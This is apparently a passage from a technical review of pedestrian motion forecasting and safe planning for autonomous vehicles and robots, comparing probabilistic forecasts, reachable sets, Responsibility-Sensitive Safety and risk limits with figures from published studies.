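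When the pedestrian was heading for the centre of the car's front, the probabilistic measure led to the correct choice more often at every level of uncertainty. The deterministic measure resulted in steering too often, because steering increased the distance to the pedestrian. When she was heading for the front corner, the two measures performed about equally.

The reason was a collision check that ran before either measure. It compared the car's path with a single predicted path for the pedestrian, and the software evaluated an emergency manoeuvre only if the two met. When the team removed this check, the probabilistic method became far more robust to uncertainty. The deterministic method could not work without the check, because the car would have braked for any pedestrian at any distance. A probabilistic planner can therefore lose much of its advantage if an earlier component uses a point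 forecast to decide when it acts.

On the test track, a dummy moved out from behind an obstruction at 1.67 m/s. A controller adjusted the dummy's speed to keep it aimed at the same point on the car, which made it even harder to avoid than a replayed pedestrian. When the dummy appeared early enough for the car to stop, the car avoided it by braking in 64.7% of runs. When it appeared too late for that, the car avoided it by steering in 88.2% of runs. In a third set of runs, the dummy would have passed just in front of the car without a collision, and the car intervened unnecessarily in half of them. The team accepted this rate because they prioritized avoiding collisions. They did not run the deterministic method on the car, so the track results can't show how much the probabilities contributed.

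### A competition won with constant-velocity forecasts

Point forecasts have also done very well. In 2023 a system built around them won the planning challenge of nuPlan, the collection of recorded drives used earlier to calibrate vehicle forecasts. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues describe the winner, PDM-Hybrid, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Its core, PDM-Closed, assumes that every other road user will keep a constant velocity. PDM-Hybrid adds a neural network that changes only the later part of the planned path, so it drives almost the same way as PDM-Closed.

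PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate plans. It simulates each plan for a few seconds against the constant-velocity forecasts and scores it for collisions, progress and comfort. The score also falls if the time to a collision becomes too short, which works as a safety margin. In closed-loop simulation, where the planner's decisions determine where the car goes, PDM-Closed scored about 93 out of 100, much higher than the learned planners in the comparison.

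This is good evidence that a simple forecast, several candidate speeds and frequent replanning are enough for most ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence about pedestrians, because even in nuPlan's "reactive" simulation only the vehicles respond to the car, while pedestrians repeat their recorded paths. Averages also hide rare failures. If a planner scores zero on one drive in a thousand because it hits someone, its average falls by less than 0.1 points. This would hardly change its ranking, even though such a collision rate would be disastrous on the road.

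Later planners have scored only slightly higher than PDM-Closed on the standard nuPlan tests. PDM-Closed did much worse on interPlan, a harder set of scenes that includes construction sites and people crossing unexpectedly. This is partly because it can't leave its lane to pass an obstacle, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its forecasts either.

### Accurate forecasts and good driving

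If a constant-velocity forecast can win a driving competition, accuracy on recorded paths can't be what mainly determines how well a vehicle drives. Dauner and colleagues found a similar mismatch for the vehicle's own path. A network trained to reproduce the human driver's path scored 86 out of 100 for similarity to that path but about 50 when it had to drive. PDM-Closed scored 42 for similarity and 93 for driving.

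*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested several forecasters of other road users' motion by connecting them to planners in a simulator. Displacement error on recorded data was a poor guide to driving performance, and errors measured while the car was driving with the forecaster were a better guide. The researchers explained that during a drive each forecast affects the car's next move and then everyone else's, which can't happen in a recording. They also found that a slow forecaster can be a disadvantage even if it is accurate, because its output arrives late.

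The two forecasters that Golchoubian and colleagues used differed by only 1 cm in average displacement error (0.34 m against 0.33 m), but their stated uncertainties were very different. The regions of three standard deviations, which should contain 99% of pedestrians, contained about 57% with the first forecaster and 98% with the second. With the same optimising planner, the first led to about five collisions and the second to three. The second forecaster's one-standard-deviation regions were too wide, containing 83% of people instead of 39%. Its training had penalised the Mahalanobis distance, the same remedy that made the Social-LSTM's regions too large. The vehicle was somewhat safer with regions that were too wide than too narrow, but wide regions create a different problem when many people are nearby.

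### How a planner runs out of paths

When a planner forecasts each person separately, the region each person might occupy grows with time, and in a crowd these regions eventually cover every way forward. The robot then stops or makes a needless and possibly dangerous detour, although people would have let it through. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

Suppose two people are walking toward a robot with 2.4 m between their centres. The robot and each person have a radius of 0.3 m, so they collide if their centres come within 0.6 m of each other. Midway between the two people, the robot's centre is 1.2 m from each of theirs. With a 1% limit on the probability of collision, the straight-line rule described earlier requires a distance of 0.6 + 2.33σ, so the robot can pass only if σ is below 0.26 m. If sideways σ grows as it did in the earlier tracking example,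 from 0.2 m at the start to 0.7 m after 2.3 seconds, it exceeds 0.26 m after about half a second. A planner that looks four seconds ahead will therefore reject the gap, although the robot would have 0.6 m to spare on each side.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better forecasts would not solve the freezing problem. If the two people are walking shoulder to shoulder, 0.8 m apart, the robot can't fit between them even if σ is zero. A planner that knew their undisturbed paths exactly would still go around them or stop. In one of Trautman's cafeteria trials, the robot ran into a wall while trying to make way for people who were passing between each other without difficulty. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies overly cautious forecasts as one cause of freezing, but it also argues that perfect forecasts of each individual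 don't prevent freezing if the planner has no model of how people and robots cooperate.

Freezing is a problem for point forecasts as well, because fixed margins around two people can close the gap between them. Confidence regions make it worse because they close gaps that a narrower margin would leave open.

Some planners try to avoid situations where the robot might freeze. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that identifies areas where the robot might freeze or get in people's way, then steers it away from them. The robot froze less often than with existing methods, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out freezing unless people cooperate.

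### Forecasting people and the robot together

Trautman's solution is to forecast everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's own. The method starts from a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It multiplies these together, then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two at that moment, h sets the distance over which the factor acts and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. When two paths are far apart the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. When they meet it falls to 1 − α, so combinations of paths that lead to a collision become improbable. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

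Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other, and each has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of stepping aside. If they act independently, both go straight 64% of the time and collide. If the factor rules out this combination, the probabilities of the other outcomes, which total 36%, must be scaled up to 100%. The pedestrian steps aside in 20 of those 36 percentage points, so her chance of doing so rises from 20% to 56%. The planner can then find a path forward that relies on her helping to make room.

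In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot about the height of a child had to travel 6 m through people getting food. A planner that forecast each person's motion separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that forecast them jointly, which could also represent several possible destinations for each person. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the joint planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

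This is the only large test described here in which real people could react to the robot. The team attempted about 800 runs to get the 488, and an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which Trautman and colleagues think probably affected the crowd. People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. They could hardly see the first version in a crowd, so the team gave it a fuller body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

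The method is harder to justify for a car. A person who doesn't step aside for a slow robot may be bumped, but a car at 30 km/h could seriously injure them, and a child or someone looking at a phone may not react at all. A planner can use joint forecasts more safely if it drives on only while it could still stop for someone who doesn't give way. The contingency plans described earlier can do this by keeping a separate branch for the case where the person keeps walking. Golchoubian and colleagues note that replayed pedestrians have an unintended benefit. Because they never make room, a planner trained among them learns not to depend on it.

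### When a new plan changes what people do

Because pedestrians react to the car, changing the planner can also undo the calibration of the forecasts. A developer might calibrate the forecast regions with a car that drives assertively, then install a planner that keeps the car out of those regions. The more cautious car gives people more room, so some of them behave differently, and the forecast errors measured with the old planner are no longer representative of those that occur with the new one.

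Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address this by calibrating repeatedly. Their method works in rounds:

1. Drive with the current safety margins, starting from zero, and record a few hundred encounters.
2. Use conformal prediction to find the margin that covers the chosen share of errors at each forecast step.
3. Move most of the way from the old margin to the new one, for example 80% or 90%.
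4. Repeat until the margins hardly change.

The recalibration happens after each change to the planner's margins, not each time the car replans on the road.

Whether the margins settle depends on how strongly others respond. Suppose the car needs a margin of 0.8 m plus half its current margin. If the developer adopts each new margin in full, the margin goes from 0 to 0.8 m, then 1.2 m, 1.4 m and 1.5 m, and approaches 1.6 m. If each extra metre of margin instead adds 1.2 m to the errors, the required margin keeps growing and never settles. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if the combined response is below one, but a developer can't easily verify this for people on a street.

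The tests used simulated vehicles, so the method is untested on pedestrians. In the first set, only one of the two vehicles used the margins, which were meant to miss at most 15% of positions. In the second, all three vehicles used them, with a target of 10%. The method that calibrated once and the one that calibrated in rounds had the same total number of recorded encounters.

| Method | Collisions | Positions outside the margin | Success | Average time |
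|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | 43% | – | 57% | 6.1 s |
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two vehicles, calibrated in rounds | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Three vehicles, no margin | 35% | – | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Three vehicles, calibrated in rounds | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
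| Three vehicles, in rounds with retraining | 0% | 7.1% | 97% | 11.9 s |

With two vehicles, calibrating once produced margins that were far too large. There were no collisions, but in some runs the vehicles blocked each other and neither moved. The average time covers only successful runs, so it understates the time lost. With three vehicles, the same procedure produced margins that were too small and missed four times as many positions as intended. Because the margins can turn out too large or too small, a developer can't correct for other people's reactions by always widening them slightly.

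Repeated calibration reduced both problems, but with three vehicles it worked well only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster in each round. Without retraining, the margins began to change again if the rounds continued. The first round has no margins, and more than a third of those runs ended in a collision, so a developer would have to do the early rounds in simulation rather than on roads, and the simulated pedestrians may not react as real ones do.

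### Becoming cautious only when the forecast fails

Another way to reduce freezing is to use wide regions only for people whose movements the forecaster has predicted poorly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this with a number, β, that represents how much confidence to place in the robot's model of a person. The model assumes that the person is heading for a known destination and prefers short routes. The probability of each step is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is higher for steps that keep the total route short.

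For example, suppose her destination is 5 m straight ahead and she takes steps of 1 m. Her total route is 5 m if she first steps forward and 6.1 m if she first steps sideways. If β is 10, the model assigns the forward step about 60,000 times the probability of the sideways step. If β is 0.05, the forward step is only 6% more likely, so the forecast spreads out in all directions.

The robot holds a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule whenever the pedestrian moves. A single unexpected step sideways is so improbable under a high β that nearly all the probability shifts to the low values, and the forecast widens at once, without the robot having to identify why she turned. If she then walks straight to her destination, the forecast gradually narrows again.

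The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The robot that adjusted its confidence in the model usually kept further away from them and reached its goal sooner than robots with a fixed high or low confidence. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adjusting robot was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adjusting the confidence brought no clear benefit and did no harm.

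These results show that caution need not slow the robot if it is directed at the right person. But the method widens the forecast only after someone moves unexpectedly, so it offers little protection if that movement is a step in front of a car. Fisac and colleagues also assume that people don't react to the robot. This assumption is safe if people help to avoid a collision, but it brings back the kind of freezing caused by ignoring cooperation.

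### When braking causes harm

A vehicle that stops too readily can also injure people. In 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking, which NHTSA linked to four collisions. NHTSA had opened its investigation a year earlier, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Uncertain forecasts may or may not have caused the braking, but anyone who makes a planner more cautious has to allow for this kind of collision.

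The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how hard the car brakes. If a motorcycle follows a car at 50 km/h with a one-second gap, it is 13.9 m behind. When the car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 13.8 m, which gives the rider 27.7 m to stop. A rider who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20.8 m before braking and, braking as hard as the car did, hits it at about 35 km/h. If the car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 2 m before the rider reacts, and the rider can stop easily.

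This is another reason to slow gently while a crossing is only possible, as in the earlier kerb example. But a probabilistic planner can also cause needless hard braking if its risk estimate jumps from one planning cycle to the next, or if it treats close passes as emergencies, as the car on Tolksdorf and colleagues' test track did half the time.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

Every planner needs a rule for how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Golchoubian and colleagues showed how strongly the choice of rule affects the result by changing only the reward for reaching the goal during training, while keeping the collision penalty at 20.

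| Reward for reaching the goal | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 15.1 s |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 14.6 s |
| 100 | 7% | 3% | 13.3 s |

The vehicle, the forecaster and the pedestrians were the same each time. The highest reward made the drives 12% shorter than the lowest did and caused about four collisions in roughly 60 drives. This changed the number of collisions more than adding uncertainty to the planner did. Comparing two planners can therefore be misleading if one accepts more risk.

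The limits on collision probability in these experiments are far too high for public roads. Fisac and colleagues used 1%, Trevisan and colleagues 5% and Golchoubian and colleagues 10%. Suppose a company instead sets a limit of one in a million per encounter, and each of its 1,000 cars passes 300 pedestrians a day. If every encounter carried the maximum risk, the fleet would hit someone about every three days. Most encounters carry much less risk than the limit, so collisions would be less frequent. But planned routes do carry some of the risk that the limit permits. In Trevisan and colleagues' tests with a 5% limit, the highest collision probability in a run averaged between 2% and 4%.

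A limit also implies how much delay is acceptable for each injury prevented. Suppose that slowing down for a person at the kerb delays two passengers and three people in the cars behind by two seconds each, or 10 seconds in total. If one such slowdown in 100,000 prevents a serious injury, people lose about 280 hours for each injury prevented. If only one in a million does, they lose about 2,800 hours. A designer who accepts the first delay but rejects the second has set a limit somewhere between the two, even without stating it. Slowdowns can also cause injuries. If one in 400,000 leads to an injury behind the car, that offsets a quarter of the benefit at the first rate.

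The people who gain time and the people who face the danger are mostly different. Passengers and other drivers each lose a few seconds to a delay, while an injury falls on one pedestrian, or on a motorcyclist behind the car, who may get nothing from the ride. The company that sets the limit on collision probability benefits from faster trips. Fisac and colleagues leave that limit to the system's designers or operators, which is reasonable for a small quadcopter in a laboratory. On a public street, this lets a company decide how much risk other people must bear, and they can't object to a limit the company hasn't disclosed.

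## Rare events and the alternative of planning for the worst case

The planners described so far accepted collision risks of 1% to 20%, but a car on public roads needs a limit many thousands of times lower. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that forecasts learned from data can't support such limits. If they are right, a forecaster can be well calibrated at 95% and still be unreliable for the events that kill people. Some engineers therefore avoid probabilities and plan for every position a pedestrian could reach, given assumptions about how people move.

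### How rare a failure must be

The lowest limit Cheng and colleagues found in research on planning among people was a 0.1% chance that someone leaves the region the planner allowed for. If each plan covers 10 seconds and carries that risk, this would happen about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate from US accident statistics that the equivalent risk for human drivers is below 1 in 10 million per 10 seconds. They argue that automated vehicles should aim for 1 in 100 million, or one violation in about 278,000 hours of driving.

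Their target may be too strict for the forecast alone, because a pedestrian leaving the region doesn't always lead to a crash. If one such departure in 100 led to a crash, a forecast that failed once in a million plans would give the same collision rate. They also accept that designers rarely demand such a low failure rate from a single component, because independent backups can catch its errors. But independence is hard to achieve here, since two forecasters may both fail to predict the same sudden step into the road.

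At such low limits, small errors in a forecast have large effects. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than forecast, a Gaussian margin meant for a 1% risk gives a 1.7% risk. A margin meant for a risk of 1 in 100 million gives about 1 in 6 million, which is 17 times the intended risk.

*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows that a planner that treats a mean estimated from samples as exact has a 50% chance of exceeding its risk limit, because the estimate errs toward the dangerous side half the time. More samples make the excess smaller but no less likely. Their method widens the margin to cover likely errors in the mean and covariance, but its guarantee still assumes that the distribution is Gaussian.

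### What motorway data show about the tail

Cheng and colleagues tested several kinds of forecast on highD, a collection of car paths filmed by drones above German motorways. They made the test easy by ensuring that every test situation had close matches in the training data, giving the forecaster each car's final lane, and counting only errors within a two-second replanning period.

Even so, Gaussian forecasts were usable only down to a risk of about 1%. Below that, the stated and observed frequencies differed greatly. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low risks. A mixture can separate waiting from crossing, but it still assumes that large departures from each action are extremely rare. A region of five standard deviations extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for other cars to drive alongside. Drivers in the recordings did occasionally swerve that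 far, so the region wasn't simply too cautious.

The team also tried quantile regression, which here meant finding the smallest convex tube that contained a chosen share of the recorded paths. This method avoids the Gaussian assumption, but its accuracy fell quickly at low risks because few or no recorded paths lay outside the tube. The lowest risk it could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Extending this trend, the team estimated that a risk of 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the US drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

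That is a long extrapolation, but a known lower bound from learning theory also grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate. A better learning method is therefore unlikely to remove the problem, though knowledge from outside the recordings, such as how fast people can run, might solve it.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on pedestrians at such low risks. The ETH/UCY recordings contain far too few people to show a one-in-a-million event. The closest evidence is the Social-LSTM test by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, in which the 99% regions missed about 11% of positions after ordinary training. Their forecaster had a harder task because it wasn't given people's destinations, but its regions were already wrong at the 99% level, where the motorway forecasts still worked.

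### A hundred million examples

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the distribution's shape, but with k past examples and an allowed failure rate of δ, its regions are finite only if (k + 1)δ is at least 1. For a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, k must be at least 99,999,999. Dividing that rate among 12 forecast steps raises the requirement to about 1.2 billion examples.

The fleet of 1,000 cars in the earlier example would record 100 million encounters with pedestrians in about 11 months, so a large company could collect them. Making the encounters comparable would be harder, because a year of driving includes snow, school holidays and changes to the software.

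The resulting region might also be useless, because its radius would be the largest error in the collection. The car would have to keep that distance from everyone, even if the error occurred only because tracking software mistook one person for another.

The same arithmetic limits what a company can prove by test driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours and argue for a target a thousand times lower. A car that exactly met this target would have about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length couldn't distinguish it from a car that never has a fatal accident. They add that the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

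### Forecasters trained to expect danger

A developer can also deliberately make a forecaster exaggerate dangerous outcomes. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) starts with an ordinary generative forecaster and trains an additional network to change which possible futures it samples, based on the robot's planned path and a chosen level of caution. One part of the loss pushes the average cost under the biased forecast to match the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, under the original forecast. A second part keeps the biased forecast as close to the original as possible.

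In their simulation, a pedestrian crossed a road at either a slow or a fast pace, with equal probability. When the slow pace would lead to a collision, the biased forecaster predicted that pace far more often. The team then reduced the pedestrian's average speed by 25% without retraining. The table shows the resulting cost over 500 runs, which is based on the time to a collision and is lower when the plan is safer. At the original speed, the ordinary forecaster with a planner that minimised average cost had a cost of 0.23.

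| Forecaster | What the planner minimises | Paths sampled | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | Cost in the worst 5% of cases | 64 | 0.37 |
| Biased | Average cost | 64 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | Cost in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 0.46 |
| Biased | Average cost | 1 | 0.34 |

With 64 samples, biasing the forecast was only slightly better than making the planner cautious. Its main advantage was that it worked as well with one sample as with 64, which matters when the planner has a tenth of a second to plan.

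Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may underestimate risk even at its most cautious settings and might be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes. Averaging over the worst 5% of cases can increase the weight given to a rare event by at most a factor of 20, so the planner would treat a risk of 1 in 100 million as 1 in 5 million. The method also doesn't change the part of the network that generates paths, so if nobody in the training data ran out from between parked cars, biasing the predictions is unlikely to produce such a path.

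The biased forecast is also deliberately uncalibrated. It suits a planner that minimises average cost, but using its exaggerated probabilities in a chance constraint would make the car too cautious.

Other researchers try to improve the training data. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) uses paths from real crashes. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) introduces a dataset of dangerous driving situations but describes it as too small to show what data-driven methods can do.

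Traffic rules can fill some of the gaps in the data. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) uses them to correct learned forecasts. The correction made almost no difference in the easier 60% to 70% of scenarios, but in the worst tenth the improvement was 9 to 19 times the average. That is encouraging, although the events that concern Cheng and colleagues are far rarer than one scenario in ten.

### Every position a pedestrian can reach

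A reachable set contains every position a person could occupy at a given moment under assumed limits on her movement. A planner can avoid the whole set without estimating how likely each position is. If the assumed top speed is 2 m/s, the set after two seconds is a disc with a radius of 4 m and an area of about 50 m².

Koschi and colleagues use this top speed and also limit acceleration to 0.6 m/s². For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, the acceleration limit restricts her possible positions to a circle with a radius of 1.2 m, centred 2.8 m ahead of her. The circle has less than a tenth of the disc's area, before the software adds room for her body and for measurement error.

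The acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² is surprisingly low. At that rate, the pedestrian would need 2.3 seconds to stop, although people can stop within a step or two. The sets nevertheless contained every recorded position of the 11 people tracked from a vehicle and of 389 others filmed in a Zurich street. One reason may be that the sets were enlarged to allow for errors in measured speed. The vehicle test also included only people who were walking. If the 400 people are treated as a random sample, the absence of misses shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 130 people would break the limits, a bound far higher than 1 in 100 million.

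Sets based only on physical limits can also stop traffic. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated vehicles that can't proceed at a zebra crossing because the pedestrian's set is too large. Its method learns smaller sets from recorded paths, one for each kind of behaviour, so it again depends on what the recordings contain.

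Koschi and colleagues shrink the sets with traffic rules. By default, a pedestrian's set includes the pavement and any crossing where she has priority, but not the rest of the road. The software relaxes these rules when she breaks them or can no longer obey them:

- If she is approaching the road too fast to stop before it, the set extends into the road by the distance she needs to stop.
- If she walks further into the road than that, the set extends across it in a strip 2 m wide, because the rules require people to cross by the shortest path.
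- If she moves faster than the assumed top speed, the software raises the limit to just above the measured speed.

When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb without priority, the narrowed set includes no positions on the road. The car would therefore drive on whether her chance of crossing was 0.1% or 20%, just as it would if it used a forecast of her most likely position.

In one of the team's simulations, a pedestrian had just stepped onto a crossing against a red light while a car approached at 50 km/h. The car could avoid her only by swerving into the next lane, but at 45 km/h it could have stopped in time. A set limited to legal behaviour gives the car no reason to slow down before she steps out.

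### Rules about what others may do

No car can rule out every collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye therefore designed a model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision. RSS defines safe distances and a required response, usually braking, when a distance becomes unsafe. The researchers prove that if all the cars on a multi-lane road follow these rules, none will collide.

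For pedestrians, RSS depends on who has priority, and on a residential street pedestrians do. In the paper's example, a person standing in such a street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. She moves 0.25 m in each phase, so the car must be able to stay at least 0.5 m away from where she stood. This distance is much smaller than the 4 m disc because the model assumes that she also tries to avoid a collision.

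On roads where cars have priority, the car may assume that a person on the pavement won't suddenly run into the road. If she enters at a safe distance, it must brake and let her pass. If she enters closer than that, the car could hit her without having caused the collision under the model's definition. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that such guarantees cover only the next one or two seconds. They also exclude behaviour for which the other person would be solely responsible.

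Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't measure the danger to pedestrians. Although a child who runs after a ball may be breaking the rules, a planner that could have foreseen it should have slowed down. RSS requires cars to compensate for some mistakes by others, but it has to exclude the rest to keep traffic moving.

The engineering society IEEE has tried to standardise which behaviour by other road users an autonomous vehicle should allow for. In an overview of its standard 2846, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, including crossings and hidden road users, the standard lists the aspects of motion for which a developer must assume a limit, such as a crossing pedestrian's speed. The overview gives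 these limits as symbols, without numerical values.

IEEE (2026) reported in May that it had published an amendment covering more situations and road users. The eight companies with active votes in the working group included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. But the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that following it doesn't guarantee overall safety. The standard's main benefit is that a regulator can ask a company which assumptions it made.

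### When the assumed limits are wrong

People can move faster than 2 m/s. IEEE's overview cites maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for a person crossing illegally, and 12.4 m/s for running.

The table shows how much the choice matters for the person at the kerb, who is 2.6 m from the car's path. It assumes she could move at full speed immediately. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could stop before she reached its path, with the reaction delay and hard braking used throughout.

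| Assumed top speed | Radius after 2 s | Highest car speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 2.8 m | 39 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s | 4.0 m | 25 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | 8.0 m | 9 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s | 24.8 m | None |

If the planner assumes a limit on pedestrian speed that nobody can exceed, the car can't move, so some people will exceed any usable limit. A limit of 2 m/s therefore has a failure rate, even though its designer doesn't state one. Checking whether that rate is below 1 in 100 million would take as much data as checking a probabilistic forecast.

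Koschi and colleagues raise the limit after a pedestrian exceeds it. Like the online conformal methods, this correction comes too late if the pedestrian starts running just in front of the car.

Assumptions about how pedestrians behave can also fail. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) acknowledges a "somewhat strict assumption" that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code. The woman killed in Tempe was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

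Worst-case sets still have advantages over learned probabilities. They include every path within the limits, even if nobody in the recordings took it. Anyone can read the limits, argue about them and test them on new data, and retraining a network doesn't change them. A learned probability of 1 in a million has no comparable justification when the training data contain only a few thousand people.

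### Keeping a stop available

A planner can use reachable sets without predicting a whole journey. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a method in which every plan is a short intended movement followed by an emergency manoeuvre to a safe state, such as a stop. The software checks that the whole plan avoids the reachable sets. If it can't find a new plan that passes this check, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous plan, which has already passed it. If the car starts in a safe state and the assumptions hold, it always has a safe manoeuvre available.

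The method trades comfort against how often the car has to use its emergency manoeuvre. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 4.6 m while a car brakes hard from 50 km/h to a stop, and 14 m while it brakes gently. The planner would therefore reject far more plans if it relied on gentle stops. If it relies on hard ones, the car can keep moving more often, but each emergency stop is more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

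### People the sensors can't see

A person hidden behind a parked van has no track to forecast from, but a worst-case planner can assume that someone is standing at the edge of every hidden area. If a car passes the van with 1 m of clearance and a person steps out at 2 m/s, she can reach the car's path in half a second. The car could stop in that time only if it were travelling no faster than about 5 km/h, which would make the planner impractical on most streets lined with parked cars.

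*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches in a driving simulator. Pedestrians emerged at random times from behind a parked truck and crossed at 1 m/s. The paper's own method used earlier simulations to estimate the probability of a collision for each position and speed of the car, and slowed the car when that probability exceeded a limit of 5% or 10%. The table shows the share of 50 runs without a collision and the average travel time.

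| Car's starting distance and speed | Probability limit | Braking at any risk | Reachable sets | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m, 2 m/s | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 94%, 38.3 s | 100%, 32.7 s |
| 120 m, 6 m/s | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 74%, 9.3 s |
| 60 m, 2 m/s | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 82%, 27.5 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The probabilistic method was about as safe as braking whenever there was any risk, and it took much less time. But it calculated its probabilities from the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals that the team used in the test, an advantage it wouldn't have on a street. Fifty runs are also too few to distinguish a collision rate of 2% from one of nearly zero, and even 2% would be unacceptable in traffic.

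The planner that used reachable sets did worse than its guarantee would suggest, even though its assumed top speed for pedestrians was exactly right. The team attributes some of the planner's collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion, a kind of error that a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover unless its designer includes it.

Without tracking a hidden person, a company could estimate the chance that someone is there by counting how often people emerge from behind parked vehicles at different places and times. Suppose one parked van in 100,000 hides someone who steps out too late for a car at 50 km/h to stop. That risk is ten times a limit of one in a million, so the planner should slow the car. Near a school at the end of the school day, the rate might be far higher, in which case the car should drive even more slowly.

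A car can also learn this caution directly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes simulated training drives in which the car slows down before it reaches a hidden area. Each drive where a pedestrian emerges is paired with one where nobody does, and the car approaches the same way in both. The model therefore has to learn to slow down because of the hidden area, not a visible person. The simulated pedestrians move at 1.27 to 2.80 m/s, so some exceed the 2 m/s limit that Koschi and colleagues used.

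### Combining worst-case sets with probabilities

A car that plans with an unrestricted reachable set slows down for everyone at the kerb. If traffic rules are used to narrow the set, the car doesn't slow for any of these people until they move. A calibrated forecast can distinguish those who are likely to cross from those who are not. But if the forecaster wrongly gives someone who is about to cross a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing, the car has no protection against that error unless something else limits its speed.

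*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that separates these tasks. It chooses an efficient path using an optimistic forecast, but only if the car could still avoid a collision by braking fully after one more planning cycle. The planner checks this emergency stop against reachable sets for visible road users and any who might be hidden. In a simulation where a hill blocked the view, it slowed the car in advance, so the emergency stop wasn't needed.

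The hopeful forecast in that test was a point forecast that assumed visible vehicles would keep a constant velocity. Planning with a point forecast can therefore be safe if a separate check covers everything else that road users might do. That check is hard to design for pedestrians, because it must either assume that they move slowly and obey the law or slow the car almost everywhere.

A probabilistic forecast can help decide which assumptions to use for each person. Koschi and colleagues suggest that software that predicts people's intentions could drop the assumption that a child playing beside the road will follow certain traffic rules. The set of positions considered reachable for the child would then extend into the road before the child moved, while the set for an adult waiting calmly at a red light would still end at the kerb. The software would only need to recognise that the child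 might run out, which is easier than estimating a probability of 1 in 100 million, though it could still miss this risk for some children.

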